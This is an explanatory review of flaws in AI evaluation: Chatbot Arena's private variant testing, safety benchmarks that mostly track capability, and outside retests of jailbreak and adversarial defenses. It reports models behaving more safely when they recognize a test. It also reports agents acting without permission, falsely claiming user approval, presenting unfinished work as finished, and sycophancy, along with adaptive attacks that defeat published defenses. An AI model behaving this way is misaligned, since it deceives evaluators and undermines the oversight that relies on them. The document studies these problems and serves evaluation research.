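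The method can compare two models that voters never compared directly, as long as a chain of comparisons with other models connects them. It assumes that the votes are a fair sample of each model's performance and that the kinds of prompts stay the same.

### What the critics found

Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, argued that Arena's practices broke these assumptions and favored a few large companies. They combined several data sources covering 2 million comparisons, 243 models and 42 providers, from January 2024 to April 2025. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, an AI company with models on the leaderboard, and they began the study after one of those models seemed to appear less often than its rivals.

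Arena removes private tests from the data it releases, so the team collected about 5,800 comparisons from the site between January and March 2025 and asked the unnamed models who had made them. Twenty-seven appeared to be Meta's, all tested shortly before the company released Llama 4 in April. Another 16 were on Arena's separate leaderboard for images. Google had 10 private models, and the team found none from academic laboratories. These counts are approximate because models sometimes misidentify their maker.

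The NeurIPS 2025 version of *The Leaderboard Illusion* adds that the provider with 27 variants then published one that took second place. The model people could download was a different version. In a statement that the programmer Simon Willison (2025) reproduced, Arena said Meta should have made it clearer that it had customized the ranked version to appeal to voters. Arena then added the downloadable version to the site.

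The team also estimated how much user data each company received, based on how often its models appeared. OpenAI's models received 20.4% and Google's 19.2%. The 83 models with downloadable weights but not fully open code and data received 29.7% in total, and 41 fully open models received 8.9%. A single model from Google or OpenAI appeared in as many as 34% of a day's comparisons, while the maximum for the start-up Reka was 3.3%. A company that serves its own model sees every prompt sent to it, while one whose model runs on someone else's servers could request only 20% of the data.

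Past prompts are useful because people ask similar things. About 7% of the prompts from December 2024 appeared again word for word in January.

To measure the advantage, Singh and colleagues trained three copies of a small Cohere model, changing only the share of training data that came from Arena. They had GPT-4o compare each copy's answers with those of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult prompts from Arena users. They also ran MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

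| Share of training data from Arena | Win rate on ArenaHard | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate more than doubled, while general knowledge did not improve. The copies became better at answering the kind of prompt that Arena users send, which is a real but narrow skill. Because an AI model did all the judging, the experiment can't show how much the win rate would have risen with human voters.

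The last complaint was about retired models. Arena officially listed 47 as retired, but the team counted 205 that had almost stopped appearing. Retiring models can distort the ratings if prompts change over time, because a retired model keeps its results on old prompts and isn't tested on new ones. In a simulation with four models, removing one halfway through, as the mix of tasks changed, altered the ranking of the other three.

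### Why the best of several scores is too high

Suppose a company tests *N* equally good variants. Each score equals the true value plus a random error, because each variant meets a different sample of voters. If the errors are independent and normally distributed with a standard error of *s*, then

expected best score = true value + *s* × *e*(*N*),

where *e*(*N*) is the expected maximum of *N* draws from a standard normal distribution. It is 0 for one variant, since the errors average out to zero, and about 2.0 for 27.

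The reason is that each extra variant is another chance to be lucky. A single score has a 2.3% chance of landing more than two standard errors too high. The chance that at least one of 27 does so is

1 − 0.977²⁷, or about 46%.

The size of the standard error depends on the number of votes. Against evenly matched opponents whose ratings are already well known, it is roughly 347/√*n* points after *n* votes, ignoring ties. This gives the following inflation for the best score:

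| Variants tested | *e*(*N*) | 1,000 votes each | 3,000 votes each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 6 points | 4 points |
| 10 | 1.54 | 17 points | 10 points |
| 27 | 2.00 | 22 points | 13 points |
| 50 | 2.25 | 25 points | 14 points |

The inflation is smaller if the errors are correlated, for example because the variants faced the same opponents in the same week. A shared error moves every score equally, so it gives the chosen variant no advantage. If the correlation between any two errors is ρ, the inflation is multiplied by √(1 − ρ). A correlation of 0.5 would reduce 22 points to about 16.

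The winner's lead also depends on real differences in quality between the variants. If their true ratings have a standard deviation of τ, the best score is expected to be *e*(*N*) × √(τ² + *s*²) above the variants' average, and a share τ²/(τ² + *s*²) of that lead is real. With 27 variants, τ = 20 and *s* = 11, the winner is expected to score about 46 points above average, of which about 35 are real and 11 are luck. So the more the variants differ in quality, the more testing helps the company find a better model, at least as judged by Arena's voters.

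Singh and colleagues tried this on the live site. They submitted two identical copies of one Cohere model, which scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. Each score had a margin of error of about 21 points, which implies a standard error of about 11. Two identical models would score at least 17 points apart about one time in four, so the gap could easily be chance. But a company that always published the higher of two such scores would gain about six points on average without improving its model. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them, and that gap is harder to explain by chance.

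Their simulations are less convincing. In the text, testing 20 variants adds about 50 points, while in a summary box, testing 10 adds about 100. The first figure implies that the variants' scores have a standard deviation of about 27 points, and the second implies about 65. Both results depend on a spread that the team chose.

### Arena's reply

In a post called *our response*, Arena objected that the spread in the simulation was arbitrary. It estimated that 50 private tests with 3,000 votes each would add about 11 points, close to the 14 in the table above. It said this gain disappears as new users vote, and that any lasting gain has to come from a better model. It also argued that a good benchmark should help companies find their best model.

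Arena also denied favoring any provider. It said that its policy on unreleased models had been public since March 2024 and that anyone could test as many variants as the system had capacity for. It said large companies tested more models because they built more, and that it had helped Cohere test nine unreleased models since January 2025, two to three times as many as OpenAI or xAI. According to Arena, it shows the best models more often, whoever made them, because users prefer that.

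On the other experiments, Arena pointed out that the two identical copies' scores had overlapping margins of error, and that the paper had left those margins out. It also said that a test with 500 fixed prompts and an AI judge does not represent Chatbot Arena.

Singh and colleagues added the missing margins to a later version but kept their main argument. In the abstract of the NeurIPS version, they still call the private testing undisclosed and report a gain of up to 112% from Arena data, though they specify that the gain was on ArenaHard. Arena also accused the paper of putting the open models' share at only 8.8%, and said the true figure was 40.9%. The later version's two figures for open models add up to 38.6%, so the two sides nearly agree on this point.

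Arena is probably right that luck adds only a modest number of points, but the effect fades more slowly than Arena claims. If old and new votes count equally, a gain of 11 points from 3,000 votes falls to 6.6 after 2,000 new votes, and it takes 30,000 new votes to reduce it to one point. Leaving out the votes cast before release would remove the gain immediately.

Arena first responded publicly that it publishes only the score of the model a company releases. Willison (2025), in *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena*, replied that this misses the central problem, since companies can still choose the best-scoring variant and hide the rest. Willison wanted a footnote beside each top model giving the number of variants its maker had tested and their scores, so that readers could judge how much of the model's score came from selection. Fresh votes don't provide that information.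 They also don't help if a company has tuned its model to voters' tastes, because new voters will probably like the same things.

### What changed in 2025 and 2026

LMArena's *Chatbot Arena Policy*, from mid-2025, stated explicitly that all providers may test several variants before release, and promised a public list of retired models from June 15. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* records later changes. In July 2025 Arena began giving less weight to comparisons that appear often, which offset some of the advantage of popular models but widened the margins of error. In September it started removing votes from users with abnormal voting patterns. It also began marking the score of any model its company had tested anonymously as "preliminary" until enough people had voted on the model after its release.

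By April 2026, Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026) required a company that wanted a score before its model's full public release to confirm in writing that the tested and released models were identical. Arena removes the model if they turn out to differ. These rules address what happened with Llama 4. The April version still let providers choose a system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before the user's message. The October 2026 policy, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, omits the sentence allowing this.

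The October policy meets only some of the recommendations that Singh and colleagues made:

| Recommendation | Arena's rules in October 2026 |
|---|---|
| Publish every score, including those of private variants | Arena gives the results to the provider privately, and the provider can withdraw a variant |
| Limit private variants, for example to three at a time | No fixed limit |
| Retire equal shares of closed and open models | No such rule |
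| Choose pairs of models so as to reduce uncertainty | Usually equal chances for public models, with adjustments |
| List every retired model | Public list |

Once Arena starts testing a public model, nobody can stop the test, and Arena publishes the score. A company can therefore choose among scores only before release, when it has the most variants.

Arena also earns money from companies it ranks. In June 2026, The Next Web reported that Arena's sales of evaluations to AI developers and other businesses had reached an annual rate of $100 million, eight months after they began. There is no public evidence that customers get better rankings, but a strict limit on private tests would restrict something they value.

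### Safety leaderboards

The same company now runs a leaderboard much more directly related to safety. On October 8, 2026, Arena introduced its Alignment Index, which compared 27 models across 90,000 sessions in which AI agents did tasks for real users. AI judges look for three kinds of failure: acting without permission, claiming that the user approved something they did not, and presenting unfinished work as finished.

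In November, Arena changed how it detects these failures, according to Releasebot's *Arena AI Release Notes*, which republishes the company's announcements. AI judges from several developers now review each session in full, and a session counts as a failure only if most of them agree. This makes sense because Arena's own research had found that AI judges favor their own answers more than people do. The new method finds more failures, so most models' failure rates rose, although the rankings stayed broadly the same. A developer that compares an October rate with a December rate could mistake the effect of the new method for a change in its model.

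The October policy on unreleased models makes no exception for the Alignment Index. If Arena applies it there, a developer could test several variants, see the results privately and release the one with the fewest failures. The best-of-*N* calculation shows how much luck could contribute. Dividing 90,000 sessions equally among 27 models gives about 3,300 each. For a true failure rate of 5%, the standard error is

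√(0.05 × 0.95 / 3,300), or about 0.4 percentage points.

The best-scoring of 27 equally safe variants would therefore appear to fail about 4.2% of the time. A private test with fewer sessions would understate the failure rate more. With 300 sessions per variant, the standard error would be about 1.3 points, and the best-scoring variant would appear to fail about half as often as it really does.

Arena announced the index on the same day as a $200 million investment that valued the company at $3.1 billion. It also sells evaluations to some of the developers whose models it ranks. This is a conflict of interest, but nobody has publicly shown that a developer manipulated the index or paid for a better place on it.

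Researchers at Prolific, a company that recruits people for online studies, built a second leaderboard by running the models themselves. *Pressure Reveals Character* (2026) tests 24 models on 904 scenarios covering 37 behaviors, such as admitting uncertainty and resisting manipulation. An AI system scored the answers, and the researchers checked its scores against those of human judges. The project's website, *Behavioural AI Safety Evaluations*, reports a pass rate and a weak spot for each model.

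When researchers choose and run the models, a developer has less chance to withdraw a bad result. But the dataset is public, so a developer can test any number of unreleased variants on the scenarios, or train on them, without telling anyone. No public evidence shows that a developer has done this. Keeping some scenarios secret would make this harder, but then outsiders could not check them for mistakes.

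## Safety benchmarks that mostly measure general capability

Many safety benchmarks rank models in nearly the same order as tests of knowledge and reasoning do, so a developer can raise its safety score just by training a bigger model. Results on these benchmarks may therefore be weak evidence of safety, even when the code works and developers publish every score.

*Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart et al., 2024) was the first paper to measure how much safety scores reflect general capability across many models and benchmarks. The term means presenting a gain in general capability as a gain in safety.

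### Turning 12 tests into one score

The team collected results on 12 capability tests for 26 chat models, which developers have tuned to hold conversations. The tests covered subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common-sense reasoning. A separate analysis of 27 base models, which lack that tuning, gave broadly similar results.

The team needed a single capability score for each model. They first converted each result into standard deviations above or below the average for that test, then added up each model's 12 results using a set of weights:

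capability score = w₁ × test 1 + w₂ × test 2 + … + w₁₂ × test 12.

Principal component analysis finds the weights that spread the models' totals as far apart as possible. The squares of the weights must add up to 1, since otherwise larger weights would always widen the spread. Tests that correlate with the others get larger weights, because a model that does well on one of them usually does well on the rest, so the differences between models add up. The total, called the first principal component, works much like a weighted average.

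This one number accounted for 70.8% of the variation in the chat models' results. If the tests were unrelated, even the best weights would account for only about 20% in a sample this small.

Finally, the team calculated the Spearman correlation between the capability score and each safety benchmark. They reversed some benchmarks' scores so that a higher number always meant a safer model.

### An example with five models

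With only two capability tests that broadly agree, the method gives both the same weight, about 0.71. Here are five invented models:

| Model | Knowledge | Mathematics | Capability score | Truthfulness | Jailbreak resistance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 15 | −1.65 | 35 | 70 |
| B | 50 | 10 | −1.36 | 46 | 45 |
| C | 60 | 30 | 0.00 | 44 | 80 |
| D | 70 | 40 | 0.93 | 58 | 50 |
| E | 80 | 55 | 2.08 | 66 | 62 |

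Model E is 1.41 standard deviations above average in knowledge and 1.52 in mathematics, so its capability score is 0.71 × (1.41 + 1.52) = 2.08.

The truthfulness ranking matches the capability ranking except that B and C trade places. If *d* is the difference between a model's two ranks, the Spearman correlation for five models is

1 − 6 × (sum of *d*²) / (5 × 24) = 1 − 12/120 = 0.9.

For jailbreak resistance, the squared differences add up to 22, and the correlation is −0.1.

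Suppose C's developer makes the model more truthful, which raises its score from 44 to 54. C passes B but stays behind D and E, whose developers may have done nothing about truthfulness. Someone who reads only the ranking would credit the wrong developers. Testing C before and after the change would show the gain.

### High, low and negative correlations

The main tables in *Safetywashing* give results for 22 safety measures of language models, and ten of them have a correlation above 0.4, the level below which the team calls a correlation low. These are some of the results for chat models:

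| Benchmark | What a high score means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understands long texts | 0.89 |
| ETHICS | Recognizes everyday moral norms | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoids common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Gives answers that an AI judge prefers | 0.79 |
| Chatbot Arena | Gives answers that visitors prefer | 0.62 |
| Discrim-Eval | Treats demographic groups alike in decisions | 0.33 |
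| CrowS-Pairs | Avoids American stereotypes | 0.29 |
| GCG | Resists one kind of automated jailbreak | −0.28 |
| MACHIAVELLI | Behaves ethically in text adventure games | −0.50 |
| Sycophancy | Doesn't just repeat the user's opinion | −0.67 |
| WMDP, biology | Lacks knowledge useful for biological weapons | −0.88 |

MMLU, one of the 12 capability tests, has a correlation of 0.83 with the capability score, so ETHICS tracks capability about as closely as a test that helps define that score. The list of safety benchmarks includes QuALITY because researchers use it in experiments on how people could supervise AI systems that know more than they do.

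More capable models score worse on some safety benchmarks. They were more sycophantic, which is a real warning. They also score worse on WMDP, but that is because it is a knowledge test with its scoring reversed, so a model can get a good safety score just by knowing very little. Ren and colleagues consider WMDP unlikely to enable safetywashing, because a more capable model scores worse. Comparing different models' WMDP scores would still mostly measure their capability.

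The name of a research area is a poor guide to how closely its benchmarks correlate with general capability. "Adversarial robustness" means resisting inputs designed to cause mistakes. ANLI, an older adversarial robustness test that uses deliberately tricky sentences, has a correlation of 0.82 with capability, while the correlations for the three jailbreak tests range from −0.28 to −0.43.

The choice of scoring rule matters too. A well-calibrated model is right 70% of the time when it says it is 70% sure. The Brier score, a common measure of this, had a correlation of 0.96 with accuracy, while a more direct measure of calibration error had a correlation of only 0.20. The Brier score, for which lower is better, combines two things:

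Brier score = (calibration error)² + accuracy × (1 − accuracy),

for a model that always reports the same confidence. A model that is right 60% of the time and says so is perfectly calibrated and scores 0.24. One that is right 90% of the time but always claims to be certain scores 0.01 + 0.09 = 0.10. The overconfident model gets the better score.

The correlations are imprecise because they are based on 26 models. A correlation of 0.62 has a 95% confidence interval of about 0.3 to 0.8, and the true uncertainty is probably larger because eight of the models are versions of Qwen 1.5. The boundary between high and low correlations is therefore uncertain, but 0.8 is clearly high.

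Ren and colleagues suggest that companies safetywash for publicity and researchers to win grants. People also tend to label anything by a famous safety team as safety research. The study doesn't measure how often these things happen, but it gives an example. Google DeepMind reported a version of the bias benchmark BBQ as a safety measure, although the benchmark's creators had included that version only for comparison. Scores on that version had a 0.77 correlation with capability.

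### What a correlation can't prove

A property can be important even if it correlates highly with capability. Suppose that five models, from least to most capable, give false medical advice in 30%, 28%, 26%, 24% and 22% of their answers. The correlation between capability and truthfulness is 1, but even the best model is too unreliable for medical advice. If each new model improved by two points, it would take 11 more models to reach zero.

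Nor does a low correlation make a benchmark valid, as Ren and colleagues point out. A benchmark that gave out random scores would have a correlation near zero with everything. Even a partly random one can look independent of capability, because noise weakens correlations:

observed correlation ≈ true correlation × √(share of the variation in scores that is real).

If a safety benchmark's true correlation with capability is 0.8 but only a fifth of the variation in its scores reflects real differences between models, the observed correlation is about 0.8 × √0.2 ≈ 0.36, which counts as low. Showing that a benchmark is separate from capability therefore also requires showing that it gives consistent results.

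*The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research* (adamk, Ren and colleagues, 2024), a LessWrong post about the study by its team, argues that safety researchers should work on problems that scaling up models won't solve on its own. Two commenters questioned the method.

The user nostalgebraist asked what the study meant by the "slope" of a benchmark, and suggested looking at how much scores vary between models. Speaking for himself, adamk agreed that this matters. If models of very different capability get similar scores, a safety method may produce a much larger gain than capability ever has, even when the correlation between scores and capability is high. For example, if five models score 50, 51, 52, 53 and 54 in order of capability, a safety method that adds 20 points would stand out, and it would be hard to pass off a bigger model as the same kind of progress. In adamk's view this is usually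 but not always true, and the paper should have said so. This limits the study's main measure, because a funder who rejected every benchmark with a high correlation would lose some useful ones.

Another reader, shash42, objected that the correlations reflect how developers happened to build past models. Newer models are more capable and may also have had more safety training, which would create a correlation even if capability did not improve safety. Benchmark developers could also lower a benchmark's correlation by choosing models with unusual amounts of safety training. adamk accepted that the correlations depend on the models chosen and may not last, but defended them as a practical starting point. He thought comparing models built with similar techniques would make the most sense.

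### What 210 benchmarks leave out

Independence from capability is only one thing a safety benchmark needs. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, reviewed 210 benchmarks using ideas from safety engineering, where risk depends on both how likely a harm is and how bad it would be. They found:

| Feature | Benchmarks | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Covers only known risks, with triggers chosen in advance | 170 | 81% |
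| Relies mainly or only on pass/fail rates | 166 | 79% |
| Uses single exchanges, not longer conversations | 143 | 68% |
| States which risks it leaves out | 72 | 34% |
| Distinguishes between levels of harm | 36 | 17% |

Only 14 of the 36 benchmarks that used levels of harm gave a principled reason for those levels. The team sorted the benchmarks by hand and describes the counts as indicative.

They recommend that benchmark authors state what they leave out, look for unexpected failures, and include known machine-learning problems such as poor performance on unfamiliar data. Authors should also account for how often a failure would occur in real use, justify their levels of harm, and report uncertainty. They should define harms clearly, record exact versions of models and tests, base prompts on real use, and keep revising the benchmark with the people it concerns. The ten recommendations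 don't include reporting a correlation with capability, which is the main request that Ren and colleagues make.

To estimate how often failures would occur, Yu and colleagues multiply the share of harmful requests that a model doesn't refuse by how common such requests are. Claude 3 Haiku refused 97.8% of requests about self-harm and 95.1% of those involving hate. In a large collection of real conversations, these made up 0.05% and 0.14% of requests. The estimates are

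0.022 × 0.0005 ≈ 1 in 90,000 requests for self-harm, and

0.049 × 0.0014 ≈ 1 in 15,000 requests for hate.

Two refusal rates that look similar therefore imply a sixfold difference in how often users would see a failure. That difference does not show which failure is worse.

The team also built a trial benchmark of how chatbots respond to American teenagers with mental-health problems. In scenarios about suicide attempts, OpenAI's gpt-5.6-sol and Anthropic's claude-sonnet-5 both gave inadequate responses 12.5% of the time. But Yu and colleagues estimated the potential harm from OpenAI's model at about 14 times as high, largely because far more teenagers use ChatGPT. That estimate could help a regulator decide which model to examine first, but ChatGPT's popularity is no reason for a school choosing between the two models to reject OpenAI's.

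### Newer models

Nobody appears to have repeated the full correlation study on models from 2025 and 2026. Several smaller studies cover parts of it.

General capability still behaves much like a single quantity. In *One Capability or Many?* (2026), one component explained 79.4% of the variation in recent frontier models' benchmark scores.

The closest thing to a replication is *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026), which covers safety benchmarks for AI agents. It ran four of them on up to 22 models from 2024 and 2025, and measured capability with MMLU and GPQA, a test of graduate-level science. One of the four, R-Judge, asks a model to decide whether records of an agent's actions are safe or unsafe. Its official score, F1, had a correlation of 0.76 with MMLU. The correlation fell to 0.16 when the score was instead the share of safe records that a model correctly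 identified. Whether R-Judge looks like a capability test therefore depends on how the same answers are scored.

R-Judge's official score has a worse fault. If a share π of the records are unsafe, a program that answers "unsafe" every time gets

F1 = 2π / (1 + π).

With π = 0.527, that is 0.69. Five of the 21 models with valid results scored lower, although all five could tell safe from unsafe records to some extent.

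AgentHarm, which gives agents harmful tasks, has the opposite weakness, because an agent that tries to do harm and fails counts as safe. Of the 18 models that completed three of the benchmarks, the small Llama 3.1 8B had the best AgentHarm score. It was also one of the weakest at science questions, so it may have scored well partly because it tried harmful tasks and failed.

Wang, Han and colleagues also found that an apparent trade-off in a small sample of models disappeared in a larger one. The correlation between AgentHarm scores and the recognition of harmless records in R-Judge was −0.64 with seven models and 0.02 with 18.

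On a separate jailbreak test, the correlation with capability was 0.08 for 21 models and 0.34 when the team expanded the group to 41. All three jailbreak correlations in the 2024 study were negative. We would expect this change from negative to positive from shash42's argument if developers have since given their most capable models more safety training, but the models and tests differ, and chance could explain the rise from 0.08 to 0.34.

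*PropensityBench* (2025) tests whether models tend to use dangerous capabilities. It uses a model's Chatbot Arena rating as its measure of capability, and reports a correlation of only about 0.10 between that rating and its safety score. A year earlier, Ren and colleagues had examined the same rating as a measure of alignment and found that it mostly reflected capability.

Safety doesn't seem to be a single quantity. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026) collected answers from 192 models on eight safety benchmarks. In a subset of 134 models, one underlying factor explained 47% of the variation, while three explained 77%. The three factors were how strictly a model refuses, how truthful it is, and how it handles requests whose harm depends on context. Truthfulness was almost unrelated to strictness.

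Some of the benchmarks reward opposite behavior. Models that did well on HarmBench, which rewards refusing harmful requests, tended to do badly on OR-Bench-Hard, which rewards answering harmless requests that look harmful. Five of the eight benchmarks test whether models refuse harmful requests, and only one mainly tests whether they refuse too much. A model that refused everything would average 83% on those six. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues don't report correlations with capability, so it is unclear which of the three factors improve in bigger models.

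### Models that recognize a test

All of these studies assume that a model behaves in a test as it would in real use. That assumption fails if the model recognizes the test and changes its behavior.

*Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues, 2026) asked 37 open models to sort conversations into tests and real use, and 24 did better than chance. Given one conversation of each kind, the best model would rate the test as more test-like 71% of the time, compared with 82% for people. The best result fell to 62% when the format of the prompts no longer gave the answer away, so some of the apparent awareness was familiarity with how benchmarks look.

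It is harder to establish whether models behave better because they recognize a test. Nayan and colleagues gave 35 models harmful requests, and the models complied with 18.0% of them. Compliance fell to 13.2% when the prompt said that a grader would assess the answer, and to 12.2% when it said that the situation was real. Models that behaved well only for tests should not have become more careful when told the situation was real. Perhaps both statements just made the requests seem more serious.

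Experiments that change a model's internal activity give more direct evidence. The talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* describes an experiment in which researchers suppressed internal features associated with fake or suspicious content in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model then mentioned being tested much less often, and its misaligned behavior increased. *Do LLMs Comply Differently During Tests?* used a similar technique on open reasoning models and found significant effects on safety behavior that varied by model. bharadwaj summarizes work by the company Goodfire and the UK AI Security Institute in which newer open models more often mentioned being tested, which made them look safer than they were.

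Even a moderate effect could distort a benchmark. Suppose that a model behaves badly in 20% of real situations but in only 5% of tests it recognizes. If it recognizes a share *p* of the tests, the measured rate is

5% × *p* + 20% × (1 − *p*).

A model that recognizes 10% of the tests appears to fail 18.5% of the time, and one that recognizes 60% appears to fail 11% of the time, although they behave equally badly in real use. If more capable models recognize more tests, safety scores will rise with capability even when safety doesn't improve.

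The evidence on whether more capable models are better at recognizing tests is mixed. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) examined the internals of 15 models and found that signs of test recognition grew steadily with model size. Nayan and colleagues, who mostly relied on the models' answers, found that size mattered only a little and that training a model to follow instructions mattered more. According to The Next Web's *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests*, the firm Neo Research found that Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.6 recognized tests and adjusted its responses in 60% of cases. The rate for DeepSeek's V4 Pro was 17%, which the researchers attributed to weaker reasoning.

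Reading a model's responses is not a reliable way to tell whether it suspects a test. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) could partly separate tests from real conversations using the internal activity of six open models, but at least 93.9% of each model's responses gave no sign that it suspected a test. When a model does mention being tested, evaluators may be unable to draw any conclusion. Heidari and colleagues cite a 2026 Anthropic document reporting that an outside evaluator declined to assess a frontier model's alignment because the model so often mentioned being tested.

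One response is to make tests more realistic. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes a tool the institute built to imitate the settings where people really use models.

Another way to catch models that change their behavior when they recognize a test is to look for odd patterns in their answers. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues told models to be especially cautious in parts of a test, then looked for models that refused requests most others accept and accepted requests most others refuse. This caught at least 90% of the altered runs, but also flagged 10% of normal models. It caught only 35% of the runs in which a model was cautious throughout. Comparing the results with the same model's earlier scores caught most of the rest, but that would not help if the model had recognized the earlier test too. The study also altered models' behavior only through instructions, and a model trained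 to avoid detection might be much harder to catch.

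## Published defenses tested again by outsiders

Researchers who publish a defense usually report its attack success rate, the share of attacks that got past it, and the figure is often close to zero. Even an accurate figure can be a poor predictor of how often attacks will succeed when someone studies the defense and tries to beat it.

### Fixed and adaptive tests

In a fixed test, evaluators use attacks prepared before the defense was known, such as the prompts in a public jailbreak benchmark. In an adaptive test, they know the defense and change their attacks in response to it. Fixed tests are easy to run and repeat, but a defense that blocks every prepared attack may still be easy to break with an adapted one.

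Image classifiers can misread a picture after tiny changes that a person would hardly notice. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) reported attacks that got past 13 defenses against such changes, all published at ICLR, ICML or NeurIPS. The researchers who proposed the defenses had tried to run adaptive tests, which use attacks designed for the specific defense, but the tests were incomplete. The word "adaptive" in a paper is therefore weak evidence that a defense works, because the result depends heavily on how hard the testers tried, and few people try their hardest to break their own work.

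### What zero successes can show

Suppose that a team makes 100 independent attempts against its defense and all of them fail. If the true success rate is *p*, the chance of this is (1 − *p*)¹⁰⁰. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − *p*)¹⁰⁰ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/100) ≈ 3%.

The test therefore can't rule out a success rate of 2%. For other numbers of attempts, the highest success rate that can't be ruled out is about 3 divided by the number of attempts.

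According to Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness*, common jailbreak datasets contain only 100 to 500 harmful prompts, and some papers use as few as 40 of them. Few papers report the uncertainty that results. The last column below shows what the upper bound would mean for someone who makes 100 more attempts:

| Attempts, all failed | 95% upper bound on the success rate | Chance of at least one success in 100 more attempts at that rate |
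|---|---|---|
| 40 | 7.2% | 99.9% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 95% |
| 500 | 0.6% | 45% |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 3% |

Even if each attempt has only a 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 100 independent attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%.

Real attempts are rarely independent. If a defense always misses the same few requests and always catches the rest, an attacker gains nothing by repeating one request 100 times but may gain a lot by trying 100 different ones. Beyer and colleagues also complain that papers confuse the success rate for a single attempt per request with the rate that counts a request as a success if any of many attempts works.

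The 3% and the 63% are both calculated as if the tester learns nothing between attempts, so that the hundredth attempt is as likely to succeed as the first. But a tester who notices a gap on the sixtieth attempt may succeed on most of the remaining 40.

### Twelve defenses tested again

Nasr and colleagues (October 2025, published at USENIX Security 2026) tested 12 published defenses with attacks adapted to each one. The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defenses, although most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero.

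Small samples can't explain a gap like that. If attacks truly succeeded 90% of the time, five attempts would all fail in only one of 100,000 tests. The original tests must have mostly measured resistance to attacks that nobody had designed for that defense.

The 12 defenses were not a random sample, so the result doesn't show what share of all published defenses would fail. The testers, who included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, also had more skill and computing power than most people who misuse a model.

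*Adaptive Adversaries* (Jain, Hartmann and Li, 2026) is a benchmark that measures how much extra attempts matter when everything else stays the same. It sets AI attackers against AI agents in 21 scenarios. The attacker sees how the agent responded and can change its approach in the next round, while the agent has no memory of earlier rounds. The attack success rate was 0–1% in the first round. Over 15 rounds it was 8.3–19.0%, depending on the model behind the agent, so a paper could truthfully report a much lower rate by counting only the first round.

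Some of the increase probably comes from repetition alone. An attacker with a constant 1% chance of success per round would have a 14% chance (1 − 0.99¹⁵) of succeeding at least once in 15 independent rounds, so the comparison doesn't show how much the attackers learned. Three attacker models together also found up to 2.4 times as many different successful attacks as the best one alone, so a test with a single attacker could miss more than half of them.

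The averages hid large differences between scenarios. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 had similar overall rates, 8.3% and 11.1%, but in one scenario attacks succeeded 60% of the time against Opus and 7% of the time against GPT-5.4. These two figures seem to be based on only 15 contests each, and their 95% intervals are 36–80% and 1–30%.

### One run is not enough

A test can mislead even if it uses the right kind of attack. *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi, Wei and colleagues, 2024) examined two defenses that were supposed to survive retraining, for models that anyone can download and retrain. The team began by rerunning the defense developers' own tests, and mostly kept to attacks that the developers claimed their defenses could withstand.

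The code for the first defense had switched off all randomness, so it gave the same answer every time. Qi and colleagues turned randomness on and ran each test five times. The results varied widely, and at two of the settings, the worst run left the defended model about as harmful as the undefended one. The published results were real, but each showed only one of the possible outcomes.

The second defense was meant to remove hazardous biology knowledge. The original paper reported that in two of three tests, retraining completely failed to restore that knowledge, and the model still scored 25% on a four-choice quiz, the same as random guessing. When outsiders reran each test five times, the highest score on all three was above 60%, close to the original model's score.

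An attacker can repeat an attack and keep the best result, just as Meta could test 27 variants on Chatbot Arena and publish one. A defense's worst run therefore matters more than its average. If each run has a 20% chance of defeating the defense, a single run will miss the problem 80% of the time, while five runs will all miss it only about 33% of the time.

The same study found a side effect that the original evaluation missed. A later version of the model with the second defense scored 4.8% on a test of school mathematics, compared with 74.4% for the undefended model, because it often produced nonsense. It seemed safer partly because it was less capable, a problem that also affects comparisons of models on WMDP.

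### A bug in the evaluation code

SABRE, a defense for image classifiers, was published in 2024 at IEEE S&P, a top computer-security conference. In the reported tests on a standard set of small photographs, attacks succeeded 11% of the time, compared with 29% against the best earlier defense. *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses* (Carlini, 2024) found that a bug in the evaluation code had weakened the simulated attacks. After Carlini corrected one line, the attacks succeeded every time.

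The authors acknowledged the problem and had released three revisions of the defense by June 2024. Carlini found a new fault in each revision that hid the defense's weakness. Attacks on the same photographs succeeded at least 96% of the time against every version. According to Carlini, the authors first said that a step added in the revisions had always been part of the defense, and later said that a version without that step matched their original experiments.

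A careful reader could have become suspicious of SABRE's results without running any code. In one table, a speech classifier got 83.6% of clips right normally and up to 95.7% right under attack, although an attack should lower accuracy. In another result, the defense classified 92.7% of images correctly when the attacker was allowed changes large enough to turn every picture solid gray. The conference accepted the paper despite both problems, which GPT-4 later spotted when Carlini gave it images from the paper and a published checklist for such evaluations.

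SABRE also looked better because it was compared with a badly implemented older method. The paper reported that attacks on the older method succeeded more than 70% of the time on handwritten digits, when the correct figure was about 11%. Ritzert found that older methods were also badly implemented in graph machine learning.

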